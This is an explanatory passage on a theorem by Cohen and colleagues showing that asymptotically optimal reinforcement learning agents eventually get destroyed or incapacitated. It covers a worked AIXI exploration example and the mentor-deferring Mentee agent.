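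The theorem assumes that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that the agent can't reach a position that gives it almost the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's destruction. They call an agent incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal freedom before it couldn't destroy itself.

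To see why the theorem holds, suppose an agent regularly has an anvil at hand, drops it 100 times, survives, and never drops it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until a 101st drop, after which it gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, because it never makes that drop. Its rewards stay clearly below the maximum, so in the second environment it falls short of the best value forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore drop the anvil again, and the same reasoning applies after every later drop.

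If each drop has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 drops and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. The probability that it survives an endless series of drops is zero.

A weaker version of the theorem covers agents that approach the best value only on average. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Cohen and colleagues report that three known agents, each asymptotically optimal in one sense or the other, all end up destroyed or incapacitated even if there is a heaven.

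None of these agents has to believe it is immortal. Destruction is deliberately left undefined in the theorem, and could mean that all later rewards are 0. An agent might think that dropping the anvil would very likely destroy it and still have to try, because it can't meet the standard if it gives up on any possible reward. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out.

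AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a simplified AIXI stops exploring. A safe action always pays 1/2. A risky action pays 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, and there is a probability of 1/2 that it never starts paying. The probability that it pays from the very first cycle is 1/4. With a discount of 0.9, trying it once at the start is worth

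1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 0.9 · 1/2 = 0.5875

which is more than the 0.5 from always playing safe, so the agent has a reason to explore early on. If it tries the risky action in cycle 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, and the agent plays safe from then on.

In this example, the agent loses only one cycle's reward if an attempt fails. If a failed attempt killed the agent, the first attempt would be worth just 0.25. Waiting wouldn't help, because the probability that the action has started giving reward approaches 1/2 but never reaches it. The agent would therefore never try the risky action.

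The anonymous specialist called it a blessing that AIXI is not guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible in every environment. He thought more exploratory versions would be much harder to control, and that a pessimistic version might be easy to control and still very capable.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. If Mentee discounts future rewards in a way that meets certain conditions, its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. Mentee never has to drop an anvil to learn what would happen, but its designers need a mentor who won't explore that way either.
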